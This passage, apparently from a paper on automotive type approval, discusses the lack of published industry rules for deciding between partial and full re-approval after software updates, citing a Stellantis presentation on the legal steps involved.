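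Developers don't seem to have published such a rule either. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) outlines the legal steps for sending approval-relevant updates to cars already on the road, including extending the approval or getting a new one. Companies may well have internal rules for choosing between a partial and a full rerun, but without published examples we can't tell whether they use anything like the staged procedure described here.
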